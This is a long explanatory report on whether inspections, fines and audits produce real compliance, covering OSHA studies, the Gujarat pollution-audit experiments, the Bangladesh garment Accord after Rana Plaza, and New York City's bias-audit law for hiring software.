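US studies have repeatedly linked inspections that end in a fine to fewer injuries, though the strength of the link has varied. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used data on 6,842 factories from 1979 to 1985 and predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. The title of Gray and Mendeloff's *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (2002) indicates that the effect later weakened.

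The most direct comparison comes from Pennsylvania manufacturers with a single site and more than ten workers. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury rates*, linked these firms' compensation claims and employment records to OSHA inspections between 1998 and 2005. Inspections with a penalty reduced injuries by an average of 19% to 24% a year for the next two years, while those without one had no such effect.

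The effect also disappeared in workplaces with fewer than 20 workers or more than 250. This matters for the 2025 discounts, which mainly help small employers. If fines do little at a firm of 15 people, a larger discount does little to reduce safety. But small firms were already getting the largest discounts, so fines may have done little there because they were so low. The study cannot separate these explanations.

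*What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, found that inspections with penalties reduced even the types of injury that OSHA's standards do not address. The researchers suggested that some inspections push managers to do more than the rules require. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the penalised factories were improving for some other reason. Citations for missing protective equipment had the largest effect on injuries, which is harder to explain that way.

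Reviews of the wider literature tend to find that penalties work. ISHN's *Study* (2015), a trade-press summary of a systematic review by Emile Tompa and colleagues, reports strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries or make them less severe. It reports limited to mixed evidence that the threat of an inspection alone does so.

Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety*, pooled 12 studies of injuries from North America and Europe and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). In the two most recent studies alone, the risk was 11% lower. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular programme, and most of the studies were observational. The review also found that high penalties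 made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. However, one American study linked lower death rates to inspections and advice but not to higher average fines.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Choosing workplaces for inspection at random removes most of the selection problem. California's state safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries this way from 1996 to 2006. In a study of these inspections published in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and number of workers.

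Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement appeared to last at least five years. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales. About 4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with almost 6% of the others. The sample included only firms with one site and at least ten workers, all in high-risk industries in one state.

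A much larger test used OSHA's national programme for workplaces with very high injury rates, which also chose some sites by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen sites, and the reduction at those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost about $4,250, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

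In a later paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same researchers (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found a larger effect. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The estimate is probably larger partly because it covers a longer period and partly because of the comparison group. Within three years of the lottery, OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost it, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the effect unless researchers adjust for it. The researchers also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit would help most.

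These lotteries randomly assigned inspections, not fines. An inspection brings advice and attention from managers as well as possible penalties, and the experiments measure the combined effect. Levine listed repairs, information from the inspector and greater awareness as possible reasons for the improvement. The evidence that inspections prevent injuries is therefore stronger than the evidence that fines do. Foley, who gave the average fine as $500 or $600, found the effect of enforcement surprisingly strong for such weak penalties, which suggests that fines don't fully explain it.

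### Publicising a penalty

A fine may also affect other companies that hear about it. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever a workplace's fines reached $40,000, and sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

A workplace fined $41,000, just over the threshold, is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference to study the effect of press releases on other workplaces nearby. After a press release, nearby workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. JLC's *Study*, a report in a building trade magazine, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%.

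This design handles selection bias better than the comparisons of fined and unfined workplaces, because employers just above and below the line had broken the rules to a similar extent. But it measures the effect of publicity about a large fine, not the effect of the fine itself, since employers on both sides of the line had to pay. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid trouble with their workers. The effect may therefore be smaller where unions are weak or local newspapers have closed, as the American Economic Association noted in its summary of the research.

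This kind of publicity also depends on the size of the fine. Under the 2009 policy, a discount that cut a fine from $45,000 to $35,000 would have prevented the press release, so other employers in the area would not have been warned.

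## Factories in Gujarat, India: two experiments on inspections and paid auditors

OSHA's lottery inspections reduced injuries, but nobody could tell how much of the reduction came from fines. Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat come closer to separating the steps between a violation and a penalty. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran both with the state's pollution regulator between 2009 and 2011. In one, the regulator doubled its inspections at 480 factories. Inspectors cited those factories twice as often, but the regulator penalised them no more than others, and their pollution hardly fell. The other experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the factories' independent auditors. The auditors then reported most of the violations they had previously hidden, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

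These violations concern pollution limits, not accidents. But a second team can measure pollution again a few days later, so the researchers could also count violations that an auditor did not record.

### The board and its penalties

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Its advisory actions range from a letter to a notice that it will close the plant in 15 days unless pollution improves. For enforcement, it can order a plant to install equipment, post a bank guarantee against further violations, or close at once. It can also have a plant's water or electricity cut off. In lecture slides on Indian environmental regulation, Pande and Ryan (2023) describe the penalties as large and infrequent.

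The inspection experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants. In 2008, the year before it began, about 36% of them had at least one reading above a legal limit. For every 100 plants, the board issued about 21 citations and 8 closure orders, according to Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018). That is roughly one closure order for every four or five plants with a violation. This rate is higher than the railroads' one fine for every forty defects, but it is measured per plant rather than per violation.

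The supplement describes one case in detail. Inspectors visited a plant on 5 September 2008, and the board ordered it to close four months later, on 12 January 2009. The plant installed equipment within 16 days. Inspectors came back twice in the next week, and in May the board ordered the plant to close again, apparently because the inspections had shown that the equipment was inadequate. The plant changed its production process eight days later, and the board lifted the order after another inspection in June.

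### Twice as many inspections

The researchers randomly chose half of the 960 plants for extra inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that each chosen plant got one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the other three quarters, or about three a year on average. The board's staff did the extra inspections but could not choose which plants to visit. The board went on inspecting the other 480 plants as it saw fit.

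The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from chosen plants. In the summary of their replication data, Duflo and colleagues report that citations doubled but penalties did not rise, although the board followed up in the same way in both groups. The share of citations that led to penalties therefore fell.

Pollution changed very little. At the end, 61.4% of readings at the comparison plants were within the limit. The extra inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Average pollution fell by 0.016 standard deviations, with a standard error five times as large. Shortly before the final measurements, the board also sent randomly chosen plants a letter reminding them of their limits, which had no significant effect either.

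*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the main paper on this experiment, attributes the weak result to where the extra inspectors went. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the board chose itself, and the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of its actions against plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, compared with more than 70% for plants more than ten times over.

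Most violations were far below that level. The table shows the final readings at plants that took part in neither experiment's changes.

| Reading | Share of all readings | Share of readings over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 61.4% | |
| 1 to 2 times the limit | 19.9% | 52% |
| 2 to 5 times | 11.5% | 30% |
| 5 to 10 times | 4.7% | 12% |
| More than 10 times | 2.5% | 6% |

If the board had closed every plant with a reading more than five times over the limit and no others, it would have acted on fewer than one in five violations.

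### Why targeted inspections achieve more

The researchers built a model of how a plant decides whether to run its pollution equipment. Running it costs money, but lowers the penalty the plant can expect if an inspector comes. The plant runs the equipment if

c < I × (V_off − V_on)

where c is the yearly cost of running it, I is the number of inspections the plant expects in a year, and V is the average cost to the plant of the penalties that follow an inspection, with the equipment off or on.

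Suppose the equipment costs $5,000 a year to run and halves pollution. The halving is close to the effect the researchers estimated, but the other numbers here are invented. A plant at eight times the limit expects $7,000 in penalties per inspection, or $4,000 if it runs the equipment. Running it saves $3,000 per inspection, so it is worth running with two inspections a year but not with one. A plant at 1.5 times the limit expects only $1,000 in penalties per inspection, so it would need six a year before running the equipment saved it money. Two inspections a year therefore reduce pollution if both are at the dirtier plant, but not if each plant gets one.

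The same logic explains why citations can double without more penalties. Suppose that out of 100 plants, 10 are extreme polluters, 30 are moderately over the limit and 60 comply. The board writes to the moderate polluters and penalises only the extreme ones. It has some idea of where to look, so when it chooses 20 plants to inspect, it finds six extreme polluters and eight moderate ones. Another 20 inspections at random would find on average two extreme polluters and six moderate ones, but the board has probably already dealt with one of those two extreme polluters. Findings rise from 14 to 22, but penalties only from six to about seven, so the share of findings that lead to a penalty falls from 43% to about a third even though the board is no more lenient than before.

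In simulations with the full model, inspections of plants chosen by the board caused three times as much abatement as the same number of inspections of randomly chosen plants. Duflo and colleagues estimate that when the board chose, half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The experiment did not test the threefold difference directly, because it only compared plants with and without extra random visits.

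The board had very little information when choosing which plants to inspect. By the model's estimates, it could see less than 2% of the variation in pollution that a plant's basic characteristics did not explain. Officials still had some idea of which plants polluted heavily. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured pollution without telling the board the results. Over the next year, the board inspected plants with readings more than five times the limit about 0.7 more times than compliant ones, compared with an average of 1.4 inspections per plant. This held after the researchers accounted for the board's own earlier readings, so officials must have had other information, perhaps from complaints or what they saw on site. According to the simulations, a regulator that knows little should concentrate its visits on the few plants it is surest about and spread them more widely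 as its information improves.

### When losing findings is sensible

Attrition in Gujarat was therefore partly the result of sensible selection. A regulator with few inspectors and costly penalties reduces more pollution by pursuing the worst cases than by treating every violation alike. In the table, readings above five times the limit make up 19% of the violations but about 58% of the pollution above the limits, according to a rough calculation that puts each reading in the middle of its band and counts those above ten times the limit as exactly ten. The researchers in Gujarat could compare penalties with measurements, but outsiders cannot check whether American railroad inspectors select as sensibly.

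The selection worked much less well in other ways. Most of the violations the board dropped were not corrected, since nearly a third of all final readings were between one and five times the limit. After a reading more than five times the limit, the board took no further action, or lifted an existing order, in about 70% of its decisions. It usually acted on the latest visit alone. When an official document cited an earlier inspection, it cited the most recent one 93% of the time, so a plant that was moderately over the limit year after year was unlikely to face a case based on its record.

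The comparison with random inspections is also a weak test. It does not show that closing a few plants works better than giving many plants small fines, as American mine inspectors do, because the board had no routine small fine to test. Nor does it show that officials are generally good at choosing which workplaces to inspect, since Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could prevent many more injuries by choosing differently.

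### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

The board's choices and penalties depend on accurate readings, and many readings came from auditors whom the plants paid. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit because it believed the board's inspections had failed. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the board must recertify audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification.

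Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the samples. The board considered the reports unreliable, so it gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them, but lost.

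Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
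3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how close the auditor's readings were to the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

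Near the end of the second year, the same engineers made unannounced checks at a sample of the other 240 plants, where auditors still worked for the plants they audited and did not expect anyone to repeat their readings. The table compares the two systems across all pollutants.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, by the independent check | 44% | 39% |
| Over the limit, by the auditor's report | 16% | 33% |
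| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual system, auditors reported only about a third of the readings that were really over the limit, compared with about 86% under the new one. The unreported readings never became findings, like the problems that aviation inspectors left unrecorded. Under the usual system, this loss would add a factor of about 0.35 to the formula for penalties.

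The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they showed compliance without being low enough to raise suspicion. For fine particles in chimney gas, 73% of the auditors' readings at ordinary plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the independent readings. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. A regulator that received such reports would have seen very few violations to act on, so the share that led to enforcement could have looked reasonably high.

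The auditors' conflict of interest mattered more than their competence or honesty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from the new system attracting better auditors.

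### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Almost all of the improvement was at the dirtiest plants. About three-quarters of the distribution showed no visible change, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not significant. The board's penalties explain this pattern well. A plant honestly reported as slightly over the limit would get a letter at most, so it had little reason to change, while a plant reported at ten times the limit could be closed. The experiment did not show that the board penalised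 the dirtiest plants more, so they probably acted because they expected it to.

The estimated effect depends on a few very high readings at ordinary plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against capping because those plants also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. In the 2018 supplement, Duflo and colleagues used logarithms, which give extreme readings less weight, and estimated a reduction of about 10% with a standard error almost as large. The evidence that the new system made auditors more honest is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced pollution.

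The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 and brought $7,300 in benefits per plant. They warned that the estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leaves out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### How much each change contributed

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Only the accuracy bonus had its own starting date. When it began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through 2009. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. The jump suggests the bonus had its own effect, but something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, so the bonus cannot explain all the improvement.

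The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. After the engineers started checking ordinary plants too, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one became more accurate at others, presumably because they realised that those readings might now be checked as well.

Higher pay alone probably did little. Audit firms that worked under both systems earned the extra income but still gave false readings at the plants that hired them. Without checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and go on reporting falsely. No separate evidence shows the effect of random assignment, but there is a strong argument that the other changes need it. If plants can still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency will get more work, whatever the central fund pays. Random assignment without checks would also leave plants free to bribe the auditors assigned to them.

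### Afterwards, and elsewhere

In a policy brief, Greenstone (2013) wrote that the researchers were working with the board to make the new audit system permanent. He recommended similar independent checks on the consultants who assess new projects' environmental impact and on the board's own staff, who may also have reasons to underreport pollution. Gujarat was also testing emissions trading, in which plants buy and sell permits to pollute. Pande and Ryan later pointed out that poor monitoring makes such markets difficult too, because a permit is worth little if nobody measures emissions honestly.

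The results of the audit experiment may not last or apply elsewhere. The experiment ran for only two years, and the engineers who did the backchecks might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. The plants were small or medium-sized and mostly made textiles. About 30% of plants in each group did not submit an audit in a given year, even though they could be closed for it. The dirtiest plants may have been the most likely to skip audits, and better auditors could not report on those plants.

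Backchecks also suit pollution particularly well, because an engineer can sample the same pipe ten days later and compare the two readings. Scoring an auditor would be harder where a finding depends on judgement, or where the condition disappears before anyone can look again. Some audits also need a long relationship. A financial auditor takes time to learn a company's accounts, and the researchers suggested assigning such auditors for more than a year at a time. Reputation can help a little where nobody assigns auditors. In a separate paper on the Gujarat market, the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

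However, in every audit market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor, and private inspections of garment factories raise the same question of who pays. The inspection results are harder to apply elsewhere. Random inspections reduced injuries at American workplaces but barely affected pollution in Gujarat. One likely reason is that OSHA can fine an employer for an ordinary serious violation, so a random visit can lead to a fine even at workplaces that are far from the worst.

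## Garment factories in Bangladesh: inspections backed by a binding contract

In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants hid most violations. Garment factories that supply Western brands have similar private audits, and before two of the industry's worst disasters, auditors either missed the danger or reported violations that nobody corrected. After the second disaster, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that obliges brands to make their suppliers correct each finding or stop buying from them. By the Accord's own count, factories had corrected about 80% of the problems by October 2017. That count included repairs that no engineer had yet checked, and 93% of factories had not finished their repairs.

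### Rana Plaza and Ali Enterprises

The owner of Rana Plaza, a six-storey building for shops and offices near Dhaka, had added more floors to it. On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in its columns, and officials ordered everyone out. The owner said engineers had approved the building, and factory managers told their workers to come back. The next morning, the building collapsed when generators started up on the upper floors during a power cut, killing more than 1,130 people.

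Auditors had visited at least two of the factories in the building. Doorey's *Lost in Translation*, a study of the later court case, covers one of them, New Wave, which did about half its work for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. The inspection company Bureau Veritas audited New Wave in 2011 and 2012 and reported 30 violations of Loblaw's supplier code. Both audits found that the factory licence was missing, which the auditors rated at their second-highest level of risk. The 2011 report also mentioned that a seventh storey was under construction. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on any of the 30 findings.

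The factory paid $1,200 for the basic audit. Bureau Veritas would have checked the building's structure for another $2,000, but Loblaw did not order this check, so correcting all 30 violations might not have prevented the collapse. Questions about the licence, however, could have revealed that nobody had approved the building for industrial use. In 2017 a Canadian judge dismissed a lawsuit on behalf of the victims, ruling that Loblaw had no responsibility to protect New Wave's workers, and ordered the plaintiffs to pay more than C$2.3 million in legal costs.

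An affiliate of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland audited another factory in the building, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019) quotes the audit report as describing "good construction quality" and says the report found the legal approvals in place. The paper was written for the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that had pressed brands for safety agreements since 2010. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) says that the audit did not cover the building's structure, and that the German government office that handles complaints against multinational companies found no direct link between the audit and the collapse. But a buyer who read that the construction was good had little reason to order a structural check.

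The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, had burned down seven months earlier, on 11 September 2012, killing more than 250 people. The factory had no fire alarm, and locked exits and barred windows trapped workers. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard that covers workplace safety, three weeks before the fire. RINA had subcontracted the audit to a Pakistani firm, which reported that health and safety were satisfactory and did not mention an illegal wooden mezzanine where many workers died.

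Kelly and colleagues question whether the auditors ever entered the building. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, reported that two inspectors did visit. In a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, RINA says that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. Managers could have locked the exits in that time, but they are less likely to have added a mezzanine. Survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them if they told auditors the truth.

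KiK, the German discount chain that bought most of the factory's output, had commissioned its own audits. KiK says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent auditor checked the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left". RINA and the organisation behind SA8000 did not release the audit reports, citing confidentiality, so outsiders could not compare them with the building.

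### How the Accord turns findings into repairs

Unions and campaigners had proposed a binding agreement before the Rana Plaza building collapsed. Two companies, PVH and Tchibo, signed one in 2012, but it needed at least four more large buyers to take effect. None joined, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory in Dhaka killed 112 workers that November. Within weeks of the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed.

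The text of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) sets out the process:

1. Each brand lists its suppliers in Bangladesh. Major and long-term suppliers get the full programme, while those with occasional orders get a limited inspection first and join the full programme if it shows a high risk.
2. A chief safety inspector, who cannot work for a brand, factory or union at the same time, sends engineers to each factory. The steering committee that appoints the inspector has equal numbers of brand and union members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.
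3. The inspector reports to the managers, the brands and the workers' representatives within two weeks, and publishes the report with the factory's repair plan within six. If there is severe and immediate danger, the inspector tells them at once.
4. The brands require the factory to complete the repairs by fixed deadlines. If it has to close for the work, it must keep its workers on normal pay for up to six months.
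5. Engineers return to check the repairs.
6. If a factory does not cooperate, its brands send a notice and then a warning, and finally stop buying from it. Every signatory has the same duty, so the factory can lose all of them.
7. A union can bring a complaint against a brand that does not do its part. The steering committee decides within 21 days, and either side can appeal to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result.

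Loblaw's code had only reserved the company's right to act on violations. Under the Accord, a brand that ignored 30 findings would be breaking a contract with the unions. Brands also fund the inspections, so factories no longer pay their own auditors. Each brand contributes in proportion to how much it buys, up to $500,000 a year. Brands benefit from cheap clothes too, but they do not choose the inspector alone.

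According to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*, the Accord had more than 100 engineers who made up to 500 follow-up inspections a month at over 1,600 factories, or one visit to each factory every three to four months. The FDA usually returned to the worst American food plants far less often.

### What factories corrected

Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) says that by February of that year, more than half of the problems in 1,358 approved repair plans were either "reported by factories as corrected" or verified by engineers. Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain* puts the overall share at about 80% on 1 October 2017. Only 120 of 1,699 factories, or 7%, had completed every repair from their first inspection. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* shows that, also in 2017, only 25 of the 107 factories that had completed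 their original repairs had no other problems outstanding.

The 80% and the 7% are compatible because a factory can have dozens of problems. If a factory has 50 and the chance of correcting each one is 95%, the chance that it corrects all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In total, 665 factories had done at least 90% of the work. But people can still die because of one locked exit in a factory that has corrected everything else, and the Accord itself said that life-threatening problems remained in too many factories.

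The records of one factory, Multifabs in Dhaka, show how much it matters whether "corrected" means reported or verified. The first inspection, in April 2014, found 102 hazards. The table adds up the fire, electrical and structural hazards that Kelly and colleagues list for 2016.

| 2016 | Hazards | Verified as corrected | Reported as corrected, not yet verified | Repairs in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
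| May, after an inspection | 131 | 68 | 3 | 60 |
| June, from the factory's own report | 131 | 68 | 35 | 28 |
| August, after an inspection | 143 | 86 | 8 | 49 |

In June, 79% of repairs were "reported or verified", but engineers had verified only 52%. The August inspection confirmed 60%. The factory's claims about fire safety seem to have been accurate, since verified fire repairs rose from 37 to 53. Its claims about electrical repairs were inaccurate. It had reported 13 more of them in June, but verified repairs rose by only two, and the engineers found nine new electrical hazards. The factory said it had done all eight structural repairs, but engineers had not verified any of them by August, more than two years after the first inspection.

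The size of the gap at one factory can't be generalized to others. The follow-up visits mattered because without them the June figure would have been accepted, much as nursing homes' own plans of correction often were. The visits also explain why the number of recorded hazards at Multifabs grew while the factory was making repairs.

By late 2017 the Accord had cut off more than 85 factories, equal to about 5% of the number it was monitoring, according to The Financial Express' *Major safety concerns still remain unresolved in many RMG units* (RMG stands for ready-made garments). Cutting off a factory is a heavy penalty, but it does not remove the hazards, and the factory can keep producing for other buyers. If its findings are then dropped from the count, the correction rate rises even though nothing has been repaired.

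The same article describes a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which mainly North American retailers had set up without union signatories. The Alliance reported that factories had completed 85% of required repairs, that 234 of 700 had finished all of them, and that it had cut off 162. Both schemes combined engineers' inspections with the threat of lost business, so that threat may have done more than the unions' right to take brands to arbitration. But the Alliance's figures are self-reported, and it may have counted repairs differently from the other scheme. Neither scheme had a comparison group of similar outside factories, so nobody can say how many hazards factories would have repaired anyway after Rana Plaza.

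### Objections

Manufacturers had to make the repairs, but brands set the prices manufacturers received. The Accord required brands to agree terms that made the repairs affordable, whether through better prices, loans, joint investment or direct payment. It also required them to keep up their orders from major suppliers for the first two years, if that was commercially viable. Even so, the prices buyers paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% between 2013 and 2018, according to research by Mark Anner cited by Kelly and colleagues. The Accord started a direct financial support programme in 2017, with one year left to run. Lower prices make it harder for suppliers to pay for a sprinkler system, and probably hardest for small ones, since the agreement did not reduce the required repairs for small factories.

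Losing orders also hurts the workers the scheme is meant to protect. The Accord requires brands to make reasonable efforts to find jobs at safe suppliers for workers who lose theirs, which is a much weaker promise than the six months' pay during repairs.

The Accord did not inspect boilers, which were the government's responsibility, and on 3 July 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory and killed 13 people. TÜV Rheinland had earlier audited the factory, including its boilers, for a Swedish brand and given it a B for health and safety, which meant no follow-up was necessary. The Accord's reports, which listed dozens of uncorrected hazards there, were already public. The programme has since added boiler inspections.

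The Accord also applied only to suppliers of the brands that signed. FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer, reports that all the national and international programmes together inspected just under 4,000 export factories, more than twice as many as the Accord covered.

The government and many factory owners objected that a foreign-led body was doing the work of national inspectors. The objection is partly reasonable, because a contract between brands and unions can end while a state inspectorate continues. But officials had not been able to keep workers out of Rana Plaza for even a day, and they were responsible for the Multifabs boiler. In 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its operation in the country. The Accord later reached a deal with the manufacturers' association to continue for another 281 days, as Just Style reported,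 and then handed over its work.

### The scheme in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers, brands and unions jointly run the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over inspections in 2020. Manufacturers had no seat on the old steering committee. The brands' legal obligations continue under a separate contract, the International Accord of 2021, which the parties renewed in November 2023 along with an agreement for Bangladesh.

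Factories are still slow to finish repairs. In RSC's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2024), about 1,009 of 1,818 factories, or 56%, were behind schedule on their repair plans early that year. TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reports 1,759 factories, more than 76,000 inspections, almost 294,000 findings and average repair progress of 81% for the Bangladesh programme at 31 August 2026. If 81% of all findings had been fixed, about 56,000 would still be open.

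The 81% is close to the 2017 figure, but inspectors have recorded many more findings since then. The manufacturer in FashionUnited counts just over 122,000 by October 2018, about 90% of them corrected, which leaves more than 170,000 recorded after that date. The 81% and the 2017 figure may also measure different things. International Accord's *Bangladesh Factories* says that the RSC has produced the progress reports since January 2026, after a decision to revise how progress is calculated.

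The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in September the parties were still preparing to negotiate its renewal. The International Accord renews automatically for three more years and has 300 signatories, its highest number so far.

The Accord's Pakistani programme began in January 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Its engineers have found over 40,000 hazards at more than 450 factories, according to TexTalks' *Pakistan accord marks 14 years since Baldia fire* (2026). Brands can still leave when an agreement ends. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that the two companies did not renew their membership in 2026. Campaigners pointed to published repair plans for one supplier of each company. Inspectors had found gates at both factories that managers could lock with workers inside, and neither factory had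 fixed the problem.

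## Required audits of algorithms: hiring tools in New York City and large platforms in the European Union

Two laws that require audits of algorithms have been in force long enough to judge, unlike the European Union's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier developers. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In New York, few employers publish an audit, and the city found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies. In Europe, auditors record violations at almost every platform, but none of the three fines so far appears to have begun with an audit finding.

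### What New York City's law requires

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

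The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that New York City's rules call for data from real use of the tool but leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

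Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. An employer violates the law by failing to have the tool audited, publish the results or give notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so persistent violations could become expensive.

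The department invites the public to report employers, and in practice it has relied on those complaints. Job applicants are best placed to complain, but they usually learn that software has screened them only if the employer tells them. An employer that does no audit and gives no notice is therefore the least likely to be reported.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

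The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may use it but consider themselves exempt, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city defined this phrase narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, the most important one, or a reason to overrule conclusions reached on other grounds. A company that says its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot tell from its website whether the claim is true. The researchers called this result "null compliance", since the absence of an audit does not show whether an employer complied.

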